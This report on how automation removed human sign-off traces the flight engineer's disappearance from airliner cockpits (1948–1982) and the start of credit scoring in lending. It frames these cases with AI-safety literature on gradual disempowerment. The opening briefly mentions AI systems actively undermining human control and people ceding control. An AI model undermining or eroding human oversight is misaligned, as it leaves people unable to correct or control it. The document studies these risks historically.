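# How past automation removed human sign-off: flight engineers, lending and trading

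## What it means to remove human sign-off, and how to find when it happened

Human sign-off means that a person must approve, check or carry out a step before it takes effect. Several industries once required it. Large airliners carried a flight engineer who monitored the engines and fuel. Mortgage lenders employed underwriters to read each application and decide whether to lend. Traders on stock exchange floors matched buyers with sellers by voice and by hand. Instruments and software now do most of this work, and usually nobody has to approve the result before it takes effect.

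It is harder to tell whether anyone decided to remove the sign-off. Sometimes a named body or firm took an action on a known date, after which nobody had to sign off. That action is the point of removal. In other cases, the person's role may have shrunk through many small changes, none of which was a decision to end it. This report calls that pattern diffuse accumulation.

The difference matters to people who study the risks of artificial intelligence, because they disagree about what losing control of AI would look like. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, covers two routes: AI systems that actively undermine human control, and people "passively ceding control". An attack by an AI system would presumably have a date, but people might cede control without any single date marking it. Past automation is one of the few sources of evidence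 on whether that happens.

### The case for a loss that nobody decides

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what keeps economies, states and cultures serving people tolerably well. People influence these systems explicitly when they vote, strike and choose what to buy. But the paper argues that most of their influence is implicit, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police, any of whom may refuse an order.

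If machines take over the work, people lose the implicit influence that came from doing it, and their explicit influence weakens too. Economies and states then drift towards whatever they already reward, whether or not it is good for people. Drift in one system also spreads to others. For example, a company that grows rich from automation can lobby against rules that would slow automation down. Eventually people can no longer command resources or meaningfully affect outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as an existential catastrophe even if no machine ever attacks people.

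Human sign-off can disappear without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to a rival that does not. Training people for a task that software will soon do looks like a waste of money, so fewer people learn it, and the case for automating it gets stronger. Kulveit and colleagues describe "the cumulative effect of many smaller shifts". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar process from a national security perspective, in which people lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

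According to the gradual view, people made many decisions, but none of them was a decision to give up control. This sets a fairly demanding standard for a historian who wants to refute it. A signed memorandum from the archives would count against the view only if it was about the human check itself, or at least settled whether the check would continue.

Kulveit and colleagues allow that a state might take people out of critical processes through "explicit policy decisions". They ask for historical analysis of similar dynamics in past technological transitions, but they also think history is an imperfect guide. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people other work to move into, whereas AI could in time replace human thinking nearly everywhere. The record of cockpits and trading floors can therefore test their mechanism, in which competition and convenience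 remove a human check without anyone choosing that result, but not their view of where the mechanism leads.

The gradual view also creates a practical problem, because most ways of measuring risk presuppose an event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists four common meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. (By the last meaning, a 1% chance of wrong medical advice with an average liability claim of $500,000 is a risk of $5,000 per consultation.) All four depend on an event. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, includes "a single decisive event" in his definition of catastrophe. Kasirzadeh proposes an alternative in which smaller harms wear down a society's resilience over time, but even there a triggering event brings on the final collapse, whereas the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues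 doesn't require one.

Engineers face the same difficulty. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method that nuclear engineers use to estimate how likely various sequences of events are to end in core damage. A common tool for this kind of analysis is the event tree, which follows a sequence of yes-or-no events and gives each branch a probability. If humans lose control gradually, without distinct events, an assessor has nothing to put on the branches. However, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does draw a gradual scenario as a pathway, with "AI displaces human labour" as one of its events.

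The International AI Safety Report also separates sudden risks from slow ones. It lists possible loss of control under malfunctions and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

### The case that people choose

The historian David Noble held that talk of technology advancing by itself mostly hides the people who benefit from it. In *Forces of Production*, a history of automatic machine tools first published in 1984, Noble (2011) argued that technology "does not necessitate" but offers a range of possibilities, and that people choose among them.

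Noble's evidence comes from American metalworking after the Second World War, when engineers had two ways to make a cutting machine run by itself. With record-playback, a machinist cut the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's motions, and replaying the tape produced copies. With numerical control, a programmer worked out every motion from the blueprint, and the machine followed those instructions. Both methods could save skilled labour, but record-playback needed a machinist every time the design of a part changed, whereas numerical control moved that task from the shop floor to an office.

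Engineers at General Electric had record-playback working in 1947, accurate to a thousandth of an inch. The year before, GE had lost a strike that closed its plants across the country. According to Harry Palmer, a GE manager, the company made no effort to promote record-playback after 1949, once it had accepted a multi-million-dollar order for numerical control equipment. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE, recalled that numerical control put the machine in management's hands, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" For some time GE kept selling tape controls that could still record a machinist at work, but it later deleted the section of the manual that explained how to do this.

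How much of this was about controlling the workforce is open to dispute, and Noble's own book contains some of the best evidence against that explanation. Buyers complained that record-playback compounded errors and that its roughly 200 electronic tubes were too much for a shop floor. GE sold only to machine builders, so the small workshops that might have wanted the system never heard of it. Only the Air Force had enough buying power to force a new method on the builders, and it wanted shapes that no machinist could cut by hand.

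Reviewers disagreed sharply about Noble's book. *David F. Noble* (2011), a memorial essay in the journal *Technology and Culture*, records that the labour historian David Brody accused Noble of dogmatism, and that another historian, Merritt Roe Smith, complained that he had disregarded economic explanations in favour of social and political ones. B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die systems company, objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books in December 1984 that small shops had adopted numerical control because it suited medium-sized batches, and that an experienced machinist still ran the process there. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book favourably, conceded that parts of it were "overstated" but doubted Kuttner's picture of the industry, because plants with more than a hundred employees held 60% of the numerically controlled equipment in 1983.

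A weaker claim than Noble's still holds: a workable alternative existed, and people whose names are on record rejected it. Yet even in Noble's telling, no single refusal decided the outcome. GE's managers, the machine builders and the Air Force each had their own reasons, and several independent inventors offered versions of record-playback over the years without success. Choices by identifiable people can accumulate in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

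In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička raises a related objection, that the gradual scenarios show societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition and that every feedback loop in them makes matters worse. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland's *War and Technology*, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

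Kulveit and colleagues could answer by pointing to Allan Dafoe, whom they cite. Dafoe argued in 2015 that economic and military competition can determine large-scale outcomes even though everyone is free, locally and for a while, to make uncompetitive choices. A manager can decline to walk through Roland's door and then lose customers to a rival who did. The two sides therefore disagree about how much people would have lost by refusing and whether enough of them could have withstood the loss, which a historian can investigate case by case.

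### A post, an approval, a step

Automation can take away a post, an approval or the execution of a step, and "sign-off" does not fit all of these equally well.

Flight engineers monitored and managed the aircraft's systems and told the pilots when something was wrong. They did not approve flights, so of all the cases this one fits the word "sign-off" least well. It belongs with the others because the rules for certain aircraft once required a third person in the cockpit to keep watch, but later did not.

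An underwriter's approval was sign-off in the plainest sense, because the lender did not lend until the underwriter agreed. When software takes over the approval, the application and the loan may look the same as before, but no person at that point in the process can refuse the loan.

A floor trader executed orders after the customer had already decided to buy or sell. But the trader could still balk at an absurd price or call the customer to ask whether the last zero was a mistake. These checks were by-products of the work, and they resemble the implicit influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They are the hardest to trace, because a check that no rule mentioned can disappear without any rule changing.

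### Formal and effective control

Formal control is what a person must do or approve under the rules. Effective control is a person's ability to notice an error and change the outcome. Suppose a company requires a manager's signature on every large payment, and 300 of them arrive in the last hour of the day. The manager has twelve seconds for each and signs them all without reading them, so he has full formal control but almost no effective control. A technician with no formal authority over a process may still have effective control, as the only person who can see that it has gone wrong and switch it off.

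Writers on "meaningful human control", an idea that grew out of debates over autonomous weapons, make a similar distinction. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) argues that a person needs not only the authority to operate a system but also an understanding of how it reaches its decisions and an effective way to intervene. The manager in the payments example has too little time to meet this standard, whether or not they understand the system.

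Much of the worry about gradual loss concerns this gap. Kulveit and colleagues expect that democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful". *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a mechanism in which institutions come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it, getting worse at exercising it each time. People would keep their votes and formal authority, but power would move elsewhere. This prediction is about politics after very advanced AI and has no data behind it yet, but a small version could occur in any office where reviewers slowly lose the habit of disagreeing with the software.

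Delegation alone is not a loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people delegate all the time and keep ways to change the rules. The paper's criterion is whether people can, in practice, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements.

A single case may therefore have two dates, one for the end of formal control and one for the end of effective control. The first, the point of removal, is usually easier to find because rule changes leave documents. Effective control may have ended years earlier, or it may continue for a time after the rule changes. Its end has to be inferred from how long reviewers spent on each decision, how often they overruled the machine, and whether anyone acted when they did.

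### Permitting, compelling and confirming decisions

Finding a dated act does not show what the act did. For example, a port's rules might require a customs clerk to stamp the papers of every container.

A permitting decision lets others do without the person but does not oblige them to. For example, the port authority might let shippers file electronically, with no stamp. A compelling decision makes keeping the person unlawful or commercially unworkable. The authority might ban paper filing, or fine any terminal that takes more than two minutes to release a container, a limit no clerk could meet. A confirming decision approves a practice that is already widespread. The authority could make one by striking the stamp from the rulebook after nine terminals in ten have stopped asking for it.

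Confirming decisions are the most likely to mislead because they come with a date, a signature and often a press release. They can look like the moment of change even though the change was nearly complete by then.

Decisions that permit the removal of sign-off without requiring it raise a subtler difficulty. Suppose a port authority lets terminals release containers without a clerk's stamp. Once a few terminals do so, shippers will leave the ones that still wait for a clerk. Within some years the port may have no clerks left, although the only recorded decision didn't require anyone to dismiss them. This fits the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe. Noble would presumably point to the port authority, which knew that its terminals competed. Both descriptions would be accurate. To choose between them, it would help to know whether the authority foresaw the result and whether it could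 still have withdrawn the permission once the result became clear.

### Five questions for each case

Five questions bring these distinctions to bear on a particular industry.

1. **Did anything require a person, and what was it?** The source might be a statute, an exchange's rulebook, a loan buyer's terms or a union contract. It might also be nothing more than the fact that no machine could yet do the job, and then there was no requirement for anyone to repeal.

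2. **Which dated act ended the requirement?** The answer should name a body or firm and a document. Some caution is in order, since regulators publish their decisions and companies mostly do not. Dated acts will turn up more readily in regulated industries whether or not they were more common there.

3. **Who could have refused?** A regulator with the power to say no is a different matter from a firm that would have lost its customers by saying it. This is where Noble's view and the gradual view come apart most clearly, and an honest answer has to include what refusal would have cost.

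4. **How far had practice changed before the act, and how far after?** If most of the change came first, the act was confirming. A sudden change afterwards suggests compulsion, and a slow one suggests permission followed by competition. The best evidence is a count over time, such as the share of loans or trades that no person handled.

5. **Did anyone ever reverse it?** In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and also have no realistic means of getting it back. A human check that returned after ten years was not lost in that sense, and its return would be an instance of the braking that Jedlička finds missing from the gradual scenarios. A check that never returned is harder to read, because people may have been unable to restore it or may simply not have wanted it back.

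## How airliners lost the flight engineer, 1948 to 1982

American regulators required a flight engineer on large airliners from April 1948, and in April 1965 they stopped requiring one on new designs. Airlines, unions and arbitrators then argued for another sixteen years about who would sit in the cockpit. Most of this happened in public and left dated, signed records, so it is a hard test for the view that human roles are removed gradually, without anyone deciding to remove them. If nobody decided to remove the engineer even here, the same is probably true of many less public removals.

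### From airborne mechanic to third operator

The first flight engineers were mechanics who travelled with the aircraft they looked after. Pan American Airways put one on its Fokkers in 1933 because its Latin American routes had few repair stations. On its Boeing 314 flying boats, the engineer could reach and repair the engines in flight. TWA changed the purpose of the job in 1940, when the engineer on its new Boeing 307 Stratoliner mainly worked controls that pilots had previously worked, even though the government had certified the aircraft for a crew of two. Nick Komons, historian of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traced the change in the agency's staff magazine, FAA World (1981).

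Airliner crews had a great deal to operate after the war. Pilots counted 188 items needing their attention in the twin-engined Douglas DC-3, the standard airliner of the pre-war years, and 445 in the four-engined DC-6. The Lockheed Constellation had 629, but Lockheed gave 395 of them to an engineer who sat sideways at his own panel, leaving the two pilots with 234. The engineer controlled engine power and kept track of the fuel.

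Instruments had begun to take over this work by 1947, when, according to FAA World, the airlines argued that automatic carburettors, fuel-flow gauges and torque meters that showed engine power directly had made the pilots' job easier. Douglas went further in the 1960s with its DC-9 jet, placing every flight control within reach of either pilot and simplifying the systems behind the controls. Its DC-9-80, which the FAA certified in 1980, had two digital computers, each able to run the whole flight guidance system alone, and an automatic throttle for all phases of flight. For the 757 and 767, Boeing planned electronic screens and automatic monitoring of the aircraft's systems, which it thought would be more reliable than a third person. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) is the source for these details of the jet cockpits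 and the fullest single record of the dispute.

Designers automated only part of the flight engineer's work and gave the rest to the pilots. Much of the later dispute was about how much this added to the pilots' workload.

### The 80,000-pound rule

After several airliners crashed in the first half of 1947, President Truman appointed a board of inquiry. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which then wrote the safety rules, followed the inquiry's recommendation to hold hearings on crew size. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main pilots' union, wanted a third crew member on four-engined aircraft. Most airlines objected. The exceptions were Eastern and TWA, which had already committed to the Constellation. In April 1948 the CAB required a flight engineer on four-engined airliners with a maximum takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds (about 36 tonnes).

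Weight was an odd criterion, since it is a poor measure of how hard a cockpit is to work. According to FAA World, the lack of an engineer had not directly or indirectly caused any of the 1947 accidents. Most of them involved the DC-4, which at 73,000 pounds was too light for the rule to cover, probably because the board wanted to limit the cost to airlines. The rule covered three types, but the Constellation already had an engineer and the Boeing 377 had not entered service. In practice, it changed only the crew of the DC-6, which airlines had flown with two pilots since April 1947.

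American Airlines asked the board to exempt the DC-6. The aircraft had no engineer's panel, so the extra man would have to ride on the jump seat, a spare seat in the middle of the cockpit, where he could reach no dials or switches and would have "nothing whatever" to do. The board refused because it thought he could add to safety even from there, as an extra pair of eyes.

The board also let the airlines decide what the engineer would do and whether to hire a mechanic or a pilot. Some chose mechanics and others chose pilots, and the two groups had rival unions. As the first jets arrived, Time called the third seat the airlines' main labour fight. A pilot could earn up to $22,000 a year and a mechanic-engineer up to $12,000, and a strike over who should fill the seat had grounded Western Air Lines for nine weeks. American and several others settled the dispute by carrying both, so a fourth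 man sat in the observer's seat on full pay with no duties. Eliminating this fourth position took nearly six years and a presidential commission. By then, pilots from ALPA, a strong union, held the third seat at all but four US airlines.

### Workload replaces weight

In 1964 the Civil Aeronautics Board published a study of jet cockpits, which concluded that crew size should depend on how complex the aircraft was to operate and how much work that made. In April 1965 the FAA, by then the safety regulator, applied the same idea by replacing the weight limit with a workload standard for every aircraft type certified after 1 January 1964.

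Under the new system a manufacturer proposes a minimum crew, the smallest with which the type may fly, and has to show that it is sufficient for safe operation. Section 25.1523 of the federal aviation regulations lists what counts:

- the workload of each crew member;
- how easily the right person can reach and use the necessary controls;
- the kinds of flying the aircraft will do.

Appendix D to Part 25 of the regulations breaks workload down further. It lists basic functions, such as controlling the flight path, navigating and avoiding collisions, and factors that make them harder, such as the number, urgency and complexity of procedures. It also covers flight conditions, such as flying on instruments.

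None of this set a numerical limit above which a third crew member was required. Manufacturers relied mainly on task/time-line analysis, which sets out the physical actions a crew must perform during a flight and compares the result with an earlier aircraft. Pilots then flew the new aircraft and gave their opinion. Douglas conceded that the time-line method left out mental work. In 1981 the FAA still had not written the minimum-crew chapter of its flight-test guide, and its evaluators relied on Appendix D and past practice.

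The FAA also took a narrow view of its powers. It believed that it could accept or reject the crew a manufacturer proposed but could not make the manufacturer test a larger one for comparison, and that it had to certify any design that met the standard. This interpretation limited its review to whether two people were enough and excluded whether three would be better. ALPA disagreed with the FAA's interpretation because the statute lets the agency's head require any test reasonably necessary for safety.

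The industry began moving to two-pilot crews before the rule was repealed. Douglas sent the FAA photographs of a two-pilot DC-9 mock-up in May 1963, and the British Aircraft Corporation also applied for a two-pilot certificate for its BAC-111 before the repeal. Delta Air Lines pilots sent a committee to examine the DC-9 and agreed in writing on 16 April 1964 to fly it with a crew of two. The president of their union, ALPA, approved the deal without argument, according to the union's own history, *Flying the Line Vol 2*. After a year of flying, the committee's chairman polled the 75 Delta pilots who flew the DC-9, and two of them wanted a third pilot.

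Douglas may even have planned a way round the old rule. A company newsletter gave the first DC-9 a weight of 78,500 pounds, just under the limit, but by the time Delta received its first production aircraft the figure was well over 80,000. So the repeal did have practical force, because the aircraft that Delta actually flew would probably have needed an engineer without it. The FAA certified the DC-9 for two pilots in November 1965. (ALPA's history has it entering service that February, which cannot be right.)

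Older aircraft types kept their flight engineers. The regulation reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Flight Engineer Requirements* still requires one on any aeroplane above 80,000 pounds whose type certificate was issued before 2 January 1964. This includes the first big jets, the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8. The 1948 requirement never ended for those aircraft, and the job lasted as long as airlines flew them.

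### The third seat on the Boeing 737

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 for two pilots in December 1967. A year earlier the pilots' union, ALPA, had adopted a policy, Article XX, that all future jets must carry three pilots, except stretched versions of twin-engined jets already certified. The certificate set only a minimum crew, so airlines and the union negotiated over the third pilot in contract talks and went to arbitration when those failed.

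In the first case, in 1970, federal arbitrators kept three pilots on United Airlines' 737s for the length of the next contract. After a long evaluation, they found that two pilots should eventually be enough but that a third would contribute to safety while the aircraft was new. The ruling applied only to United, but it influenced Western, Wien and Frontier, which also accepted a third pilot. In 1971 another arbitrator let Aloha Airlines use two pilots because it flew in fair weather and light traffic. In 1973 another arbitrator kept three at Wien Air Alaska, whose conditions looked more like United's. Airlines therefore flew the same aircraft, under the same federal certificate, with different numbers of pilots, and in each case someone had weighed the local circumstances.

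It is less clear that the third pilot on a 737 was much of a safeguard. He had no station of his own and sat on the jump seat, which the FAA reserved for its inspectors. Because an inspector could take the seat without notice, airlines could not give the third pilot any duty that the other two pilots depended on. ALPA spent years trying to negotiate "meaningful duties" for these pilots.

Airlines negotiated the removal of the third crew member one contract at a time. Piedmont's pilots accepted a crew of two in return for higher pay and shorter hours, according to the second part of Komons's history, also in FAA World (1981). Frontier's pilots agreed to similar terms in 1976, and ALPA placed their branch under trusteeship as punishment for breaking with the union.

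In 1977 Wien decided to cut its 737 crews to two pilots. Its pilots walked out on 8 May and stayed out for almost 22 months. Crew size was only part of the grievance, according to *Flying the Line Vol 2*. Wien also routinely dismissed new pilots on the anniversary of their hiring and immediately rehired them, which kept some on probation for five years. In 1979 an emergency board created by President Carter ended the strike by getting both sides to accept two-pilot crews. That left United and Western as the only American airlines with three people in the cockpit of a 737.

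### The DC-9-80 and the presidential Task Force

Meanwhile the DC-9 had grown. The Series 50 was 29 feet longer and 44,000 pounds heavier than the first version, the Series 10, and could carry 50% more passengers. The FAA compared each version with earlier ones, and credited the Series 50 with eight cockpit changes that reduced workload and the DC-9-80 with ten more.

ALPA could not agree on when a stretched aircraft counted as a new one. In May 1974 its executive board ruled that the DC-9 Series 50 was new and needed three pilots. In November its board of directors, led by DC-9 pilots, overturned that ruling and resolved that every version certified from 1975 onwards must have three. This position was hard to defend because the Series 50's cockpit was almost identical to the previous model's.

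The DC-9-80 was the first aircraft beyond that line. Douglas applied to certify it in August 1977 and flew more than 1,000 hours of tests, with FAA staff taking part in 40% of them. Some flights imitated an airline's schedule, with crews flying for three consecutive days, by day and night and through busy airspace. During these flights, evaluators introduced equipment failures and had a pilot pretend to be incapacitated. All the evaluators thought two pilots could fly the aircraft safely, and the FAA certified it on that basis in August 1980.

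A lot of money depended on whether the DC-9-80 needed a third pilot. FAA World reported that the aircraft was 40% more fuel-efficient than the Boeing 727, at a time when fuel prices had risen 55% in a year. A third pilot could add $200,000 a year to the cost of each aircraft, partly because an airline needed four crews to keep one aircraft in full use. Eliminating the position would save airlines that money, but it would also eliminate pilots' jobs.

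ALPA called a nationwide stoppage for 2 March 1981. In February the new Secretary of Transportation, Drew Lewis, met the union's president, J. J. O'Donnell, and announced that an outside panel would review the certificate. O'Donnell promised that ALPA would abide by the result, and the union called off the stoppage. On 5 March President Reagan appointed Fred Drinkwater of NASA, Lieutenant General Howard Leaf of the Air Force and John McLucas, a satellite executive, to the panel. The White House explained that the question would normally go to the FAA, which then had neither a head nor a deputy. McLucas had once run the FAA, whose work the panel was reviewing.

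The three men held ten days of hearings and reported on 2 July. They found that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that the FAA had been right to certify it. They also found that two pilots could "potentially" fly the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310 safely, subject to each aircraft's own certification tests. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported the decision as a blow to the union.

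Tom Ashwood, ALPA's secretary, thought the exercise was also a way out. He later said that O'Donnell had arranged it with Lewis and that the results "were known beforehand". This is only Ashwood's recollection, and he had wanted to fight on. But Jack Bavis, O'Donnell's executive administrator, remembered that O'Donnell had never really believed the DC-9 needed a third pilot.

### What the accident records could show

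Boeing and ALPA had both brought accident statistics, and McLucas and colleagues trusted neither set. Boeing claimed a better record for two-pilot jets, but its figures did not show that crew size affected the accidents. ALPA had made two-pilot aircraft look worse by adding propeller-driven types with a higher accident rate. The FAA had applied its own rules inconsistently in a study that favoured two-pilot jets. When the Task Force reapplied those rules, it excluded 50 accidents that the FAA had kept, and the two-pilot jets' advantage disappeared.

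The Task Force then examined raw data on scheduled passenger flights by American jets from 1971 to 1980. It found 230 accidents and recorded 14 variables for each. It classified 74 as crew-related because federal investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two crew | Three crew |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
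| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The difference in the first row favors the smaller crew and was the only one to pass the Task Force's test of statistical significance, but most of it came from the Boeing 747. Investigators counted any serious injury aboard as an accident, and many of the 747's accidents were turbulence injuries to passengers or staff, which a smaller crew would hardly have prevented.

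By contrast, the last row shows that two-pilot jets had about 65% more crew-related accidents per hour flown. But the table also implies that their flights averaged around 55 minutes, against an hour and 48 minutes for the three-crew aircraft. Most accidents happen near airports, so shorter flights raise the accident rate per hour. Accidents per departure are the fairer measure, and those crew-related rates were close.

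Comparing aircraft types has another weakness, because a 747 differs from a DC-9 in many ways besides the size of its cockpit crew. The 737 allowed a better comparison, since some airlines flew it with a cockpit crew of two and others with three. The Task Force compared those operations too and found no significant difference. Investigators had recorded what happened in each of the 74 crew-related accidents, but they had not asked in any of them whether crew size mattered.

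The Task Force concluded that the two records were statistically indistinguishable, and then that two-pilot aircraft were "at least as safe". The second statement is stronger than the first. With only 74 relevant accidents divided between two groups, a modest benefit from a third person could easily have gone undetected. The figures do rule out a large benefit fairly convincingly, since two-pilot jets had by then made more than 19 million departures and a serious defect in the arrangement would have been hard to miss.

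### The unions' case

ALPA argued that three pilots were safer than two, without claiming that two were unsafe. Manufacturers fit duplicate systems so that a single failure does not bring down an aircraft, and the union said a third pilot would back up the other two in the same way. It answered the complaint that he was redundant by saying that redundancy was the reason to have him.

The best support for this came from reports of near misses rather than accidents, which pilots and controllers could submit voluntarily to NASA. The Task Force picked out near-collisions in which a crew of three had seen the other aircraft in time to avoid it. The third member had seen it first in 37% of them. If all three had been equally likely to see it first, the figure would have been 33%, so the third member was doing at least a full share of the looking out, despite having a poorer view. The figure does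 not measure how often a pilot would have seen the same aircraft a second or two later.

In reports to the same scheme, crews of two appeared to stray from their assigned altitude more often. Of 282 such reports, 149 came from twin-engined aircraft, and the Task Force could work out crew size in 86 of those. After allocating the rest in proportion, it found that crews of two very probably had the higher reporting rate, and it got a similar result for distractions. McLucas and colleagues accepted both findings but gave them little weight, because the reports were voluntary and unverified and because accidents and rule violations showed no matching difference. This was a reasonable way to judge overall safety, but altitude errors and distractions are the kind of problem a crew member without a formal task might catch, and most such errors never appear in accident records.

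Other evidence was less favorable to keeping a third crew member. In a federal study of approach and landing accidents, the third crew member had warned the pilot of a deviation in only 2 of the 12 cases where one was aboard. In a trial that United and ALPA ran on the 737, the third crew member spotted more traffic than either pilot, but everyone taking part had an interest in the outcome. Collision records included only twelve collisions in thirteen years, too few to settle the question.

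The Task Force counted 59 cases of sudden illness in flight between 1971 and 1980, 49 of them on aircraft with three crew. No known case had led to a fatal accident on a scheduled American airline. Manufacturers pointed out that a third crew member could create difficulties too, because if an engineer collapsed at his panel, a pilot would have to leave his seat to deal with him and work the panel.

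The unions had a stronger argument about broken equipment. Airlines may dispatch an aircraft with certain items out of order, and these could include the automatic systems that had justified a smaller crew. The Task Force thought the FAA had dealt with this adequately for the DC-9-80, but recommended that future certification of crew size test combinations of failures.

ALPA most wanted a direct comparison, with crews of two and three flying the same difficult scenarios in a simulator. The FAA had said it lacked suitable facilities. The Task Force encouraged more use of simulators in general but rejected this test, reasoning that training, personality and cockpit design would probably obscure any effect of crew size. The one experiment that would have compared the two crew sizes directly never took place.

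The Task Force also argued that distractions in the cockpit should be dealt with by removing them. It said cabin staff could handle passengers' problems without calling the cockpit, and electronic collision warnings could do more than another person looking out for aircraft. In effect, it proposed replacing the third crew member's informal checks with equipment and procedures, some of which did not exist yet. The FAA had chosen its main collision-avoidance system nine days before the report came out and did not expect production units for at least three years.

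### The 767s on the assembly line

United's pilots had led the opposition to smaller crews, but they dropped it within six weeks. On 13 August 1981 they ratified a contract that let the airline fly its 737s with two pilots and its future 767s with whatever number the FAA certified. ALPA's executive board waived Article XX to allow this. The union had promised to accept the Task Force's verdict, but an official of its United branch gave a different reason for the change, saying the extra pilot had "put us in a very unfavorable competitive position". Congress had deregulated the airlines by then, and United was competing with carriers that did not pay for a third crew member.

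Boeing had designed a two-pilot cockpit for the 767 but planned to equip the first series for a crew of three. In mid-1981 it expected certification for three crew in July 1982 and for two the following February. The FAA approved two-pilot operation when the first aircraft were already coming off the line at Everett, according to a summary of an article by Hamilton (2026), so Boeing had to rework finished cockpits. The rework was worthwhile to Boeing's customers because they would save on crew and could share pilots between the 767 and the smaller 757, which had a matching cockpit.

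Some airlines still wanted a third person in the cockpit. Australian Aviation's *Two Versus Three* reported that Ansett, in Australia, had ordered its 767s for a crew of three, and that Boeing would also certify a two-pilot version "for those who want one". Eastern Air Lines, the first customer for the 757, had agreed under union pressure to keep the flight engineer, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

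### Permission, competition and confirmation

The 1965 repeal made it possible to remove the flight engineer from new designs. It allowed manufacturers to propose two-pilot crews but did not require airlines to use them. The certificates for the DC-9, the 737 and the DC-9-80 also permitted two-pilot crews without requiring them, and United flew a two-pilot aircraft with three crew members for more than a decade. Arbitrators held the change back in 1970 and 1973. No government act during this period made it unlawful to keep a third crew member.

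Airlines removed people from existing cockpits mostly through contracts, at Piedmont, Frontier and finally United. Each contract dealt specifically with the third seat, and the people who agreed to it knew what they were giving up and often got something in return. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the position disappeared through many small, scattered changes.

The Task Force's report looks more like a national decision than any other step in this change, but for small jets it largely confirmed existing practice. In 1980 two-pilot aircraft already made 42% of scheduled passenger departures in the United States, although they were only about 24% of the fleet. The report had more effect on the 767, where two-pilot crews were not yet established. It opened the way to two pilots on larger aircraft and, with relief crews, on long flights. Formally the Task Force could only make recommendations,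 but ALPA had promised to accept them, so the union could not refuse.

Competition played a part, as it does in the account by Kulveit and colleagues. Once some airlines were allowed to fly without a flight engineer, saving $200,000 a year on each aircraft, airlines that kept one were at a cost disadvantage. The certification method also let small changes accumulate. Because the FAA compared each new DC-9 with its predecessors, the aircraft could change a great deal over fifteen years without any single comparison showing a dramatic difference. Even ALPA, which was watching for the point at which a stretched aircraft became a new one, could not agree on where that point was.

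Yet the regulators always had a choice. When the FAA dropped the weight rule, it already had applications for two-pilot jets, so it must have foreseen at least the immediate result. The law also let the government amend or revoke a certificate at any time if safety required it. The government could therefore still have restored the third seat, though doing so would have become more expensive every year. It reviewed the evidence in 1981 and decided not to. On balance, the flight engineer disappeared through a series of decisions that competition pushed toward two-pilot crews.

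The loss of effective control is harder to date. An engineer at the Constellation's panel had plenty of control, while the man on the jump seat of a DC-6 or a 737 could do little more than speak up when he saw something wrong. On those aircraft the formal post remained after most of its control had gone, and eliminating it removed a modest amount of informal checking that nobody had managed to measure.

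ALPA, which now opposes proposals for single-pilot flying, presents the earlier move from three crew members to two as more orderly than it was. The FAA had certified the 737 for two pilots before United received its first one, and ALPA had promised to accept the Task Force's verdict before its members had examined any evidence. *Aviation's Safeguard* (Freeze, 2022), an article in the union's magazine, says instead that Boeing required a crew of three on the first 737s and that ALPA agreed to two only after rigorous testing had proved the idea safe.

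## How lenders stopped requiring an underwriter's review, 1956 to 2004

American lenders shifted credit decisions from loan officers to statistics over about half a century. Most kinds of loan have no specific date on which a loan officer's judgement stopped being necessary, but federally insured mortgages do. On 29 May 1998, the federal government published a rule under which these mortgages no longer needed a person to review the borrower's credit if approved software had accepted the application. The rule drew one public comment, whereas airlines, unions and arbitrators had fought for more than a decade over the third seat in the 737's cockpit.

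### Scorecards and the loan officer

In the early 1950s, a loan officer usually decided whether to grant a personal loan after considering the applicant's job, debts and apparent character. In 1956 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded Fair, Isaac and Company, which later sold scorecards to lenders. Lenders used a scorecard to assign points for facts on the application form, such as years in the same job, and compared the total with a cut-off.

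Lenders calculated the points from records of past accounts. Suppose homeowners held 60% of the accounts that customers repaid and 30% of those they did not. Owning a home then doubles the odds of repayment, so if the average applicant's odds are 9 to 1, a homeowner's are 18 to 1. The scorecard uses logarithms so that a clerk can add points instead of multiplying odds. On a scale where every 20 points doubles the odds, owning a home is worth 20 points. (Real scorecards correct for overlap, because homeowners also tend to have steadier jobs, which earn points too.) The cut-off depends on how much a bad loan loses compared with what a good one earns. If it loses fifteen times as much, the lender breaks even at odds of 15 to 1 and should refuse anyone whose score implies lower odds.

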